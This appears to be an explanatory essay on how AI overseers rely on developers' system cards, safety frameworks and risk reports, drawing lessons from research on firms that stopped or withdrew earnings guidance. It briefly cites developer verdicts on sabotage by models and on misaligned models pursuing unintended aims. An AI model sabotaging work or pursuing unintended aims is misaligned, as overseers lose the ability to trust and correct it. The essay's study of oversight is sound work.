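# AI risk assessment when developers' own reports can no longer be relied on

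## What do overseers take from AI developers, and why does it work as an anchor?

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an advanced AI model could do, how likely that harm is, and how well the safeguards around the model would prevent it. Regulators, private evaluators and government testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do this work. These overseers all depend heavily on the companies that train the models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments rest on public information and publicly accessible products. Those assessments therefore depend on what the developers have decided to let people see.

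Developer guidance is whatever a developer officially says about its models' capabilities, risks and safeguards, and about what it will do if the risks grow. An overseer uses this guidance as an anchor when they start from such a statement and adjust it up or down. The alternative is an independent estimate, based on evidence that the developer neither produced nor selected.

### What developers publish

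A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Overseers mostly read it for the model's capability level. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at CB-1, below CB-2. Anthropic had explained these labels three weeks earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new chemical or biological weapons.

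Those labels matter because of a second document, the safety framework, which is a published policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the developer will apply when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written for governments, describes the core of most frameworks as "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use weapons of mass destruction, then the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. One early framework was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Some of this disclosure is required by a California law in force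 since January 2026, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 and the EU's AI Act, though Just Security, a law and policy forum, notes that neither state's law lets regulators halt a deployment.

An overseer takes a promise from the developer's framework and, by reading the framework alongside the system card, a judgement about whether a threshold has been crossed. For Opus 5.5, the judgement was that the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and the promise was to apply the same expanded biological safeguards that Anthropic had put on two earlier models.

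The third document is the risk report, a periodic written argument about how much risk a developer's models pose overall. Anthropic published the first under its policy, *Risk Report* (2026), in February and planned a new one every three to six months. The February report covers all the company's models, including those used only internally, and assesses their safeguards as well as their capabilities. Its verdicts were "very low" for the danger that AI speeds up research uncontrollably, "very low but not negligible" both for sabotage by the models and for known types of chemical and biological weapon, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new types. The verdicts carry no probabilities, so readers have to decide what "very low" means.

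### From an internal test to an official's briefing

Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Heron. An internal team tests it on troubleshooting biology experiments, and it gets 61% of the questions right. That figure depends on the scoring and on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, outsiders who rerun such tests often find errors in the original set-up, or a model that reacts surprisingly strongly to small changes of wording. Nobody outside the company has rerun Heron's test or knows whether twenty attempts per question would have raised its score to 75%.

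The staff then have to turn 61% into a judgement, but the threshold is defined in words. They must decide whether a model with this score "replaces" a rare expert, and they conclude that it does not. In a real decision of this kind, Anthropic held its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the successor's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but complained that readers could not tell what higher number would have triggered it. No outsider has checked the step from Heron's score to "below the threshold", and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

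Suppose Heron did cross a lower threshold. The company then moves to the second stage of the usual internal process, in which it adds safeguards and tests them. It installs filters, and few of its own testers get past them. Only the company knows how skilled the testers were and how long they tried.

Next comes the system card, for which someone chooses which results to include and how to phrase them. Brundage and colleagues write that public documents rarely give enough detail to show the exact conditions of a test, or whether a developer softened or withheld unwelcome findings. Heron's card includes the 61% in a table and the verdict in a summary.

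An analyst in a ministry reads the summary and writes one line for a briefing: "Heron: below threshold for novel weapons, safeguards in place." The line leaves out the uncertainty and the fact that this is a company's opinion of its own test. If a second agency repeats it, an official may count two government sources when the only source is the company. This can happen even if everyone involved acts in good faith and the 61% is right.

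Outsiders sometimes get access earlier through an external review, in which a developer gives an outside body non-public material and lets it assess the evidence or the conclusions. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report in this way (METR, 2026). But developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of these reviews, so an overseer cannot assume that a given number has been reviewed.

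The path from a developer's claim to an overseer's action can be very short. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser". Azhar, Méndez and Thomas (2026) reported in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the largest American banks that same day to warn them. A source said in a story carried by RTÉ that the company had briefed senior officials before the release. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* reported that by Friday the Bank of Canada had met Canada's major banks about the same model.

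Government testers published their own results within a week of the announcement, but the banks had already been warned by then. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, read this as support for the company's claims. The results do broadly support them, so the anchor was right in direction. However, the institute measured skill in hacking challenges and simulations, which does not confirm the company's claim about every operating system and browser.

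### Why relying on developers is reasonable

Even a diligent, independent overseer may rely on a developer's figures, partly because the developer has the models and some of them are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff were using heavily for coding and data generation and that it had no plans to release. Outsiders can test Model 2 only if Anthropic lets them, whereas they can test an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, without permission.

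The developer also has the logs, so it can see how people use a model, which attacks on the safeguards succeeded, and what went wrong during training. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls the result an information deficit between industry and government. The paper lists what developers could report to close this deficit, from upcoming training runs to near misses. Much of that information exists only inside the companies, so even a well-funded regulator would have to ask for it.

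Overseers also draw on developers' staff and computing power. The people who built a model know its quirks and have spent months learning how to get good work out of it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so overseers can't repeat the training themselves, and testing is getting expensive too. The British testers found that Mythos did better the more computing power they paid for. A tester with a small budget will therefore tend to underestimate a strong model, while its developer can afford to keep testing.

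There is also some evidence that developer guidance is informative and not only advertising. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". A company interested only in looking safe would be unlikely to do that.

It is therefore sensible for overseers to start from the developer's number, but they may not move far enough from it. People who adjust from a starting figure often adjust too little. It is also easier for an official to repeat a published verdict than to depart from it, because only a departure has to be justified. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warns that claims based on test scores increasingly influence regulatory decisions.

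### Earnings guidance, the closest well-studied case

Financial analysts have depended on companies in a similar way for decades. Many companies issue earnings guidance, a public forecast of their own coming earnings or sales. Analysts publish forecasts of the same figures for investors. They are supposed to think for themselves, but they can't see the order book as managers can. Managers also have a stake in what analysts conclude. The case is useful because some companies stop giving guidance while analysts keep forecasting, and the true earnings come out soon afterwards. Researchers can then compare how accurate the forecasts are with guidance as an anchor and without it.

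They do so mainly with two measures. Forecast error is how far a forecast is from what happened. Forecast dispersion is how much forecasters' estimates of the same quantity differ from one another, usually expressed as a standard deviation. In an invented example, three analysts forecast the earnings of a company that goes on to earn $1.70 a share, first in a world where the company had told them to expect $2.00 and then in one where it had told them nothing.

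| | With guidance of $2.00 | Without guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst A | $1.95 | $1.50 |
| Analyst B | $2.00 | $1.80 |
| Analyst C | $2.05 | $2.10 |
| Actual earnings | $1.70 | $1.70 |
| Average forecast error | $0.30 | $0.23 |
| Dispersion (standard deviation) | $0.05 | $0.30 |

With guidance, the analysts nearly agree, but they all err in the same direction because they share an anchor that was 30 cents too high. Without guidance, they disagree six times as much but are, on average, slightly closer to the actual figure. If the guidance had been accurate, losing it would have increased their errors as well. So a rise in disagreement does not by itself show that forecasts have got worse. Agreement can mislead in AI evaluation too, since three evaluators who all rate a model's risk as "low" may have read the same system card rather than reached that view separately.

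### Five ways an anchor can fail

A *withdrawn* anchor is one that the developer stops supplying. Overseers at least know that they have lost it, and the earnings studies are most directly relevant to this kind of failure. A developer can have good reasons for withdrawing an anchor. Anthropic issues its system cards when it releases models, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause may well reduce risk, but it may also leave overseers with fewer system cards and so less information about the newest models.

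An anchor is *redefined* when a developer changes what a label or threshold means but keeps the label. Anthropic's policy once described a threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April 2026 Anthropic specified the first meaning and called the edit a clarification. It may have been one, but an overseer who had assumed the second meaning would have been tracking a different threshold all along, and a report of "not crossed" would have looked the same before and after the edit.

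A *biased* anchor is skewed toward the developer's interests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that its older version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Marketing creates pressure to overstate capabilities. Stanford HAI describes companies that test a model on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about its abilities. A single developer can feel both pressures, so an overseer has to judge which is likely to be stronger for each claim.

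Sometimes a developer has a figure that it does not share. When an anchor is *kept secret* rather than withdrawn, overseers may never learn that it exists. Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of the February risk report but left the heading, so readers know that something is missing. Outsiders learned of Model 2 because Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models. A developer that published only system cards would have had no occasion to mention it. Some secrecy is justified because details of safeguards can help attackers, and Brundage and colleagues accept this while arguing for much deeper outside access.

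Last, the developer can be *honestly mistaken*. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, or having it reason step by step before answering. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. In August 2026 it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that this led the company to revise an earlier verdict on chemical and biological weapons for the worse. Looking for a motive doesn't help catch errors like these, because there is none. They may also become more common as models outgrow the tests. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete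 tests no longer registered gains in its models' abilities.

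## What happened to forecasts when single companies stopped giving guidance?

Between 2002 and early 2005, more than 200 American companies stopped giving quarterly earnings guidance, each at a time of its own choosing. The effect on analysts' forecasts needs careful interpretation because the guidance was never neutral. Managers had reasons for setting it where they did, and analysts had their own reasons to keep their forecasts close to it.

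### Guiding analysts to a figure the company can beat

Investors judge quarterly earnings against the consensus, which is the mean or median of analysts' latest forecasts. Earnings of $1.00 a share are good news if analysts expected 98 cents and bad news if they expected $1.02. A manager who can't raise earnings can therefore still get analysts to lower their forecasts. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) describes the "earnings-guidance game" that critics accused companies and analysts of playing, in which analysts start with optimistic forecasts and then walk them down to a level the company can beat.

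*Expectations Management and Beatable Targets* (Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki, 2006) found much of this pattern in public guidance from 1995 to 2001. Managers were more likely to guide when analysts' early forecasts were too high. Analysts reacted quickly to guidance, and those who received it were more likely to finish with a forecast the company could meet or beat. Managers were also more likely to guide when analysts already agreed with one another, so some of the close agreement in forecasts for guided companies probably came before the guidance.

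In the sample used in *To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Houston, Lev and Tucker, 2008), companies that kept giving guidance had met or beaten analysts' consensus forecast in 83.3% of the previous year's quarters, compared with 69.2% for companies that were about to stop. If forecasts erred equally in both directions, the rate would be not much above half, so even the companies for which guidance was working badly met or beat the consensus more often than chance would suggest.

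*Analysts' Incentives to Overweight Management Guidance When Revising Their Short-Term Earnings Forecasts* (Feng and McVay, 2010) offers a reason why many analysts do not correct for this bias, even though doing so would make their forecasts more accurate. A company that sells new shares pays investment banks to handle the sale, and in those years underwriting departments paid large bonuses to analysts who helped win the work. An analyst hoping for such a bonus wants the managers' goodwill and can gain it by adopting their guidance.

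Feng and McVay measured how far analysts revised their forecasts after 4,985 pieces of quarterly guidance between 1994 and 2005. Analysts typically revise their forecasts by about 50 to 80% of the change that a company's guidance implies. They gave guidance 27% more weight when the company went on to announce a share offering within a year, and the extra weight raised their forecast errors by 40% on average.

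In an invented example, two analysts expect earnings of $2.00 a share and the company guides them to $1.50. The first analyst moves 60% of the way toward the guidance and forecasts $1.70. The second wants the company's business, so moves 80% of the way and forecasts $1.60. The company then earns $1.68, which is 2 cents below the first forecast and 8 cents above the second. The second forecast is less accurate, but it pleases the managers because the company beat it.

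The extra weight analysts gave to guidance before a share offering did not make their forecasts more accurate, as it should have if the guidance deserved that weight. Feng and McVay compared analysts who had responded to the same guidance. Those at investment banks gave it more weight than independent analysts, who had no underwriting to win, and analysts whose bank later won the work gave it more weight than the rest. Feng and McVay could not completely rule out that some other feature of companies selling shares explains the result, but it's hard to think of one that would influence only the analysts at investment banks.

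Michel (2013), in *Investor Overreaction to Analyst Reference Points*, showed that analysts use the company's guidance range as a frame of reference and noted that this may keep their true beliefs private. So when guidance stops, readers may see some of the analysts' own opinions for the first time.

### Which companies went quiet

On 13 December 2002 Coca-Cola announced that it would stop giving earnings guidance, hoping investors would look at its long-run performance instead. AT&T and McDonald's soon made similar announcements. But most companies that stopped did not announce it, so they are hard to find.

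Houston and colleagues therefore counted a company as having stopped if it had guided in at least three of four consecutive quarters and then gave no guidance for the next four. A commercial database of company forecasts gave them 353 candidates. When they searched news archives, they found that 94 of these had given guidance during the later four quarters that the database had missed. They dropped those 94, along with 13 companies that stopped guiding only after the study period and 24 that other firms had taken over, which left 222. They compared these with 676 companies that had guided in at least three of the four quarters both before and after.

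So more than a quarter of the apparent stops in guidance were gaps in the records. Of the 222 companies that did stop giving quarterly guidance, only 31 also stopped giving annual guidance, so most analysts still had a company figure for the year. Houston and colleagues got the same results whether or not a company had dropped both.

The companies that stopped giving guidance were doing badly, and their results were getting worse before they stopped. The table gives the share of companies in each group, four quarters before the stop and in the last quarter before it. For companies that continued, the researchers picked a comparable quarter at random.

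| | Stopped: four quarters before | Stopped: last quarter before | Continued: four quarters before | Continued: last quarter before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made a loss | 24.3% | 32.4% | 18.5% | 17.2% |
| Earned less than a year earlier | 39.2% | 52.3% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| Met or beat the consensus | 75.7% | 63.5% | 80.2% | 82.7% |

In the year before companies stopped giving guidance, their shares trailed the market by 24 percentage points on average, while shares in the other companies kept pace with it. In a statistical model that controlled for size, risk of lawsuits, share-price volatility and other factors, companies were more likely to stop if they had falling earnings, missed forecasts or a poor share price, or if their earnings were weak in the following year. Managers presumably foresaw some of that later weakness. Houston and colleagues still named poor performance as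 the main reason for stopping in the final version, published in 2010.

Managers did not give this reason. Only 26 of the 222 companies announced the decision. Twelve of them said that earnings were hard to predict, ten said that they wanted to focus on the long term, and five gave no reason. The evidence for the long-term explanation is weak. Houston and colleagues found no rise in total long-term investment after companies stopped guiding, and only tentative signs of more research spending among those that did any research.

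The complaint about unpredictable earnings has more support. While these companies were still giving guidance, analysts' forecasts for them were on average about twice as dispersed as those for the companies that continued. About 20% of the companies that stopped had also recently changed or announced a change of chief executive or finance chief, against 9% of the others, so some decisions to stop may reflect a new executive's views on guidance and have little to do with bad news.

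By October 2006, 68 of the 222 companies (31%) had resumed guidance, typically after six quarters without it. There is some evidence that these companies had fewer losses and better earnings during that gap than the companies that did not resume. This fits the idea that managers stop giving guidance while the news is bad and resume when it improves, although Houston and colleagues thought the group too small for a thorough analysis.

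### Forecasts after the guidance stopped

Forecasts became more scattered and less accurate. Houston and colleagues compared the year before a company stopped giving guidance with the year after. They measured dispersion and forecast error as a share of the company's stock price so that they could pool large and small companies. Relative to companies that kept guiding, dispersion rose by 0.02% of the share price and forecast error by 0.03%. On a $40 share, that is 0.8 cents of extra disagreement and 1.2 cents of extra error per quarter. These amounts are small, but median dispersion at the companies that stopped had been only 0.08% of the share price, so the rise in dispersion was about a quarter of that.

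In the previous section's invented example, analysts without the biased guidance disagreed more but erred less. When the companies Houston and colleagues studied stopped giving guidance, analysts' disagreement and errors both increased on average. Quarterly guidance, though biased, seems to have held information that analysts could not replace within a year.

The number of analysts covering these companies also fell by 0.58 relative to companies that continued giving guidance. Most of this relative decline was growth that the companies that stopped had missed. Their average was 7.5 analysts before they stopped and only 0.07 lower a year later, while companies that continued gained 0.70 analysts over the same period.

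Companies that stop giving guidance often promise to publish more about their strategy and what drives their earnings. Houston and colleagues checked this for 97 of the companies by reading each one's earnings press release, management's commentary in the quarterly filing, the presentation on the earnings call, and any special announcements. They counted forward-looking statements in eight categories, excluding earnings and sales forecasts. After the guidance stopped, 46 companies made fewer such statements, 21 made the same number, and 30 made more. The decreases averaged 3.6 statements and the increases 2.6.

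The cuts varied by topic. The number of companies that reported nothing about operational changes, such as restructuring or new stores, rose from 22 to 33, while the number that reported nothing about capital spending fell from 47 to 32. An analyst trying to rebuild the missing forecast from other company statements would therefore have had fewer inputs, on average, and a different mix of them.

### Why a study of announced decisions gave different answers

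Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2006), in *Is Silence Golden?*, studied only companies that had publicly renounced quarterly guidance. They searched press releases and call transcripts from October 2000 to January 2006 and found 96 such companies, of which 72 stopped guidance altogether and 24 switched to annual guidance. Their working paper agrees with Houston and colleagues on the main points, that the companies had poor share-price records and that the dispersion and error of analysts' forecasts rose more than at companies that kept guiding. But Chen and colleagues found no significant fall in analyst coverage, and they concluded that companies disclosed more in other ways after they stopped.

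The two teams probably got different results on coverage because they studied different companies. Houston and colleagues looked separately at the 20 companies in their sample that announced the decision at about the time they stopped giving guidance. Coverage fell by 0.18 analysts at these companies, too little to distinguish from chance, and by 0.58 at the companies that stopped without announcing it. The announcers had better earnings and less uncertainty about them, so analysts had more reason to stay. A manager who explains a decision may also keep analysts' goodwill, though nobody tested that. Twenty companies are too few to show that announcing prevents a loss of coverage. Chen and colleagues also compared single quarters on either side of the announcement, which would miss analysts who dropped coverage later in the year.

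The two teams measured disclosure differently. Chen and colleagues counted the words in earnings press releases before and after the decision to stop guidance. Of the 86 companies they could compare, 56% published longer releases afterwards, and the increase remained after they adjusted for the time of year and for poor results. But a longer release does not necessarily contain more about the future. Chen and colleagues also found that companies wrote more when they reported a loss, presumably because they had more to explain. Houston and colleagues counted forward-looking statements, which is closer to what a forecaster needs, although their count treats vague and precise statements as equal. Companies that announce the change may also try harder to offer something in return, in which case both findings could be correct for their own samples.

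In both studies, the information companies added did not make up for the guidance they stopped giving. Press releases grew in Chen and colleagues' sample, but forecasts still got worse. In Houston and colleagues' sample, forecast dispersion and error rose by similar amounts whether companies announced the change or stopped quietly, so an open explanation did not noticeably help analysts to forecast.

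### How quickly investors read the silence

According to a well-known argument, companies cannot hide bad news by keeping quiet. Suppose investors know that a group of companies are worth between $10 and $20 a share, and each company knows its own value. If all of them are silent, investors will pay the average, $15. Every company worth more than $15 then gains by publishing its value. The ones still silent are worth between $10 and $15, so investors now pay $12.50, and every company worth more than that publishes too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unraveling, and it requires investors to draw the right conclusion from silence at every step.

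Zhou and Zhou (2020), in *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, tested whether investors allow for the bad news that a lack of guidance implies. They first confirmed that companies without guidance for a quarter tend to report worse earnings than companies with it. Shares of the companies without guidance fell 0.41% relative to similar-sized companies between two days before the earnings report and five days after it, and the shortfall was 0.59% when measured against quarters with guidance. Investors had taken the silence as better news than it was, because otherwise share prices would already have been lower before the report.

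Zhou and Zhou attributed the delay partly to limited attention, which they measured by the number of news stories and analysts following each company, and partly to limits on short selling (betting that a share's price will fall). When prices react slowly to silence, managers feel less pressure to give guidance, and Zhou and Zhou found less guidance where prices were slowest to adjust. Their data cover any quarter without guidance, including quarters in which no company had changed its policy, so the size of the effect may differ for companies that stop for good.

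Investors reacted much faster when a company announced that it was stopping. In Chen and colleagues' working paper, share prices fell by an average of 4.8% over the three days around the announcement. Most of these companies reported earnings at the same time, but the 4.8% is adjusted for the surprise in those earnings. Share prices fell more where analysts then made deeper cuts to their forecasts for the following quarter, so investors seem to have read the announcement as a warning about future results, and on average they had reason to. Share prices fell less at companies that said they wanted to focus on the long term.

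How soon outsiders learn of bad news can therefore depend on whether a company announces that it is ending guidance. An announcement gives them a date and a reason to ask questions, but if the company just leaves the figure out, they may not notice until the results arrive. Even after an announcement, outsiders learned some things later than before. Chen and colleagues found that once companies stopped guiding, their share prices moved less in the direction of the coming earnings news during the weeks before the report.

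### Analysts' work became more valuable

Analysts remained useful after companies stopped giving guidance. *Earnings guidance stoppage and the value of financial analysts' research* (Palmon, Peng and Yezegel, 2023) found that share prices moved significantly more in response to changes in analysts' buy or sell recommendations after a company had stopped guiding. The increase was greater at opaque companies and at those whose earlier guidance had been broken down into components. Analysts also wrote more frequent, longer and more detailed reports on companies that had stopped guiding, and included more forward-looking information.

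This finding is consistent with the rise in forecast error. Palmon and colleagues measured how much investors learned from analysts. When a company stops giving guidance, investors can learn more from an analyst even if the analyst's earnings forecasts become less accurate, because the company no longer tells them the same things first. The analysts' extra work did not fully replace the guidance, at least for quarterly earnings, but it did produce information that investors were willing to trade on.

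When companies resumed guidance, the effect reversed. This is some of the best evidence in this literature that guidance itself affects what analysts contribute. If the effect came only from some fixed difference in the companies that stopped, it should have persisted after they resumed. The reversal is not proof, because companies tend to resume when their results improve, and the value of an analyst's opinion may also depend on those results.

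### Did the silence cause the worse forecasts?

Houston and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causes. Cause is hard to establish here because troubled companies are harder to forecast anyway. For example, a retailer that is losing customers and may have to close a third of its shops might stop giving guidance because its managers don't know what next quarter's earnings will be. Analysts wouldn't know either, so their forecasts would be more scattered and less accurate that quarter even if the managers kept publishing a number.

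The studies guard against this to some extent. Houston and colleagues compared each company with its own past and with companies that continued giving guidance, and they adjusted for the size and direction of its earnings changes. These controls account for forecasting difficulty that later showed up in the results, but not for uncertainty that was real at the time and never affected earnings. If the retailer closed no shops and its earnings barely moved, it would look in the data like a stable company that analysts had struggled to forecast for no apparent reason, and the regression would attribute their difficulty to the lack of guidance.

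It is also impossible to observe what would have happened if the same companies had kept giving guidance, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Managers who were struggling to predict their own earnings would not have issued figures as reliable as those of earlier years, so losing their guidance may have done less harm than a comparison with those years suggests. Some of the earlier accuracy may also have been artificial. Critics of guidance have long complained that managers cut spending or adjust their accounts to hit a figure they have published, which would make forecasts close to that figure look accurate.

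*Do Firms Get “Stuck” Issuing Quarterly Earnings Guidance?* (Call, Melessa and Volant, 2024) examines 70 companies that suspended guidance in spring 2020 and had not resumed by the end of 2021. The pandemic gave every company an excuse to stop, and investors did not punish those that did. The 70 companies' shares beat the market over the following year, while shares of companies that had stopped between 2010 and 2019 did worse than the market. Call and colleagues conclude that some sound companies had wanted to stop for years and had kept guiding only because they feared a fall in their share price. If so, the companies that stop in ordinary times are mostly those whose news is bad enough that they accept the fall, and the forecasts in the older studies come disproportionately from them.

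## What happened when hundreds of companies withdrew guidance at once?

Most of the companies that stopped giving guidance between 2002 and 2005 were already in trouble, so it is hard to tell how much the loss of guidance itself hurt forecasts. In spring 2020 the pandemic gave strong and weak companies the same reason to stop giving guidance at the same time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Management Guidance Withdrawals During the Pandemic* reports that 851 companies announced withdrawals between 16 March and 31 May.

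A company that withdraws guidance takes back a forecast it has already published, whereas one that stops guidance issues no new forecasts. For example, a company might tell investors in February to expect earnings of $4 a share for the year, then tell them in April not to rely on that figure, without replacing it. This used to be rare. Aaron (2021), in *Withdrawal of Management Earnings Guidance During the Covid-19 Pandemic*, searched the regulatory filings of 1,670 American companies with guidance in effect and found that 751 of them (45%) withdrew it between March and May 2020. Fewer than ten had done so in each of the two preceding months. Even the financial crisis of late 2008 produced nothing comparable.

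On 4 March, the US securities regulator had told companies to consider updating earlier statements that the virus had made materially inaccurate, and reminded them that the law gives forecasts some protection. But lawyers warned their clients that a company that published a revised figure might face claims that it had a duty to keep revising it. Withdrawing the figure avoided that risk, and in many cases it was also honest. General Electric, for example, said on 9 April that it could not forecast "with reasonable accuracy" how long the pandemic would last or how quickly its markets would recover.

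### Uncertainty or bad news?

Hope, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Silence Golden Sometimes?* whether companies withdrew guidance because they could not predict their earnings or because they expected bad ones. They compared 272 companies that withdrew guidance in March 2020 with companies that had issued guidance before February and had not withdrawn it by the end of June. They measured each company's exposure to the pandemic by how often COVID-related words appeared in its earnings calls.

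Companies were more likely to withdraw guidance if they were more exposed, if their share prices had become much more volatile, or if their business was cyclical or labour-intensive. Exposure had a larger effect where the risk of lawsuits was high, which fits the lawyers' advice. Expected future performance had no significant effect, although it had been one of the main predictors of stopping guidance in the earlier studies.

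The word count is a questionable measure of exposure. Aaron found that companies in industries with heavier job losses talked about the pandemic less on their calls, so the count could rank some of the worst-affected companies as lightly exposed. Aaron measured exposure by the fall in employment in each company's industry between February and April 2020, when furniture stores, for example, lost 39% of their jobs and supermarkets gained 2%. Companies in industries with heavier losses were again more likely to withdraw guidance, so that result does not depend on the word count.

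However, job losses reflect damage as well as uncertainty. A furniture chain with all its shops closed may not know what it will earn this year but still be quite sure the figure will be terrible. The better evidence against the bad-news explanation is that expected performance did not predict withdrawal, although a non-significant result from 272 withdrawals can't rule out a modest effect.

Investors and analysts mostly behaved as if the withdrawals reflected uncertainty. Hope and colleagues found unusually heavy trading when companies announced them, but no significant fall in share prices. Analysts' average earnings estimates did not change significantly either, but their forecasts became more dispersed, as had happened when individual companies stopped giving guidance on their own. Losing guidance seems to have made analysts less certain about earnings, but not more pessimistic.

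Share prices may already have reflected some of the bad news. In Aaron's larger sample, the shares of withdrawing companies did 1.5% worse than expected in the days just before the announcement and did not fall further when it came. Investors already knew that lockdowns had closed many companies' shops.

### Why silence cost companies less in a crisis

According to the unraveling argument, silence reveals bad news. This assumes that each company knows its own value and that investors know it does, and neither assumption was reliable in 2020.

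In the earlier example, companies were worth between $10 and $20 a share, with values spread evenly over that range. If only nine in ten know their own value, the rest have nothing to publish and must stay silent, so companies with bad news can hide among them. The unraveling then stops when the price of a silent company reaches $12.40, the average value of all the companies that stay silent. Any company that knows it is worth more than this publishes its value.

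If only half the companies know their value, the price of a silent company settles at $14.14. Out of every 100 companies, 50 are silent because they don't know their value, and these are worth $15 on average. About 21 more are silent because they know they are worth less than $14.14, and these are worth about $12.07 on average. The average for all 71 is $14.14, so investors pay a fair price for the group. But a company that knows it is worth $11 is priced $1.74 a share higher than in ordinary times, because fewer companies know their value.

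This helps explain why share prices did not fall when companies withdrew guidance. It also means that the lack of a fall does not prove every company was honest about its reasons. When many companies can't forecast, investors can value the silent ones correctly on average and still badly overvalue those that are hiding something.

### How analysts coped

*Analyst Research Activity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Bilinski, 2023) examines 644,630 quarterly earnings forecasts for 5,899 companies from January 2018 to March 2022. Analysts responded to the shock by issuing 72% more earnings forecasts in March 2020 than in the same month before the pandemic, and about 14% more from April to December. They also published 80% more revenue forecasts in March, and more than twice as many target prices.

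Analysts also kept covering the companies. About 93% of those who followed a company in 2019 still followed it in 2020, compared with 79% the year before. Companies that stopped giving guidance in the early 2000s did not gain analysts as other companies did, but in 2020 analysts could move to few companies that offered better information.

Forecasts became less accurate despite the extra work. The average error for first-quarter 2020 results was 76% higher than for first quarters before the pandemic. Errors peaked in the second quarter of 2020, when the lockdowns had their full effect on results, and were still 19% above their pre-pandemic level in the first quarter of 2022.

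Bilinski argues that these figures are unfair to analysts because companies had become harder to forecast. He therefore divided each error by a measure of uncertainty, the variance of the company's share-price movements over the previous 100 days, excluding movements explained by general market factors. By this measure, analysts' errors were larger than before in the first quarter of 2020 and similar or smaller for the rest of that year.

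With this adjustment, analysts appear to have done about as well as anyone could expect, rather than much worse than before. But the result depends heavily on dividing by the variance, which is the square of the typical price movement. Suppose an analyst's average error rises from 10 cents to 30 cents a share, while the share price's typical daily movement rises from 1% to 2%. The variance rises from 1 to 4, so the adjusted error falls from 10 to 7.5 and the analyst appears to have improved by a quarter. If we divide by the typical movement instead, the adjusted error rises from 10 to 15 and the analyst appears to have got 50% worse.

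The 100-day window may also have contributed to the pattern. For a forecast made in early March 2020, most of the preceding 100 days had been calm, so the adjustment allowed for little uncertainty. By June the window included the crash, so the adjustment allowed for far more.

To the extent that losing guidance made share prices more volatile, adjusting forecast errors for volatility would remove some of the error that the missing guidance caused. Aaron found that volatility rose in the days around a withdrawal, although it then fell below its level before the announcement. The adjusted figure is useful for judging analysts' skill, but an investor who had to act on a forecast in April 2020 still faced the unadjusted error.

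Investors paid more attention to analysts. Bilinski estimates that share prices reacted 83% more strongly than before the pandemic to an earnings forecast revision of the same size. But reactions to revisions in revenue forecasts and target prices weakened in the same model, and the average price movement around a forecast rose only from 4.7% to 5.0%.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the loss of guidance, because the pandemic arrived at the same time. Bilinski's 76% comes from comparing all companies before and during the pandemic, including those that kept their guidance. Hope and colleagues followed individual companies through their withdrawals, but these were the companies most exposed to the pandemic, and analysts would probably have disagreed more about them anyway. The most direct evidence is that prices reacted more strongly to analysts' revisions when company guidance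 was scarcer than usual, which agrees with Palmon and colleagues' finding that analysts' work becomes more valuable once a company stops guiding. The 2020 evidence therefore supports the earlier results on disagreement and the value of outside analysis, but it does not isolate how much the missing guidance reduced accuracy.

### When a pause became permanent

Nearly all the withdrawals looked temporary. Hope and colleagues found no company that said in its withdrawal announcement that it was ending guidance for good. Aaron found that 136 of the 751 had already reinstated guidance by the end of August 2020. Companies were more likely to have done so if their shares had done well since the withdrawal, and less likely if they were in industries with heavy job losses.

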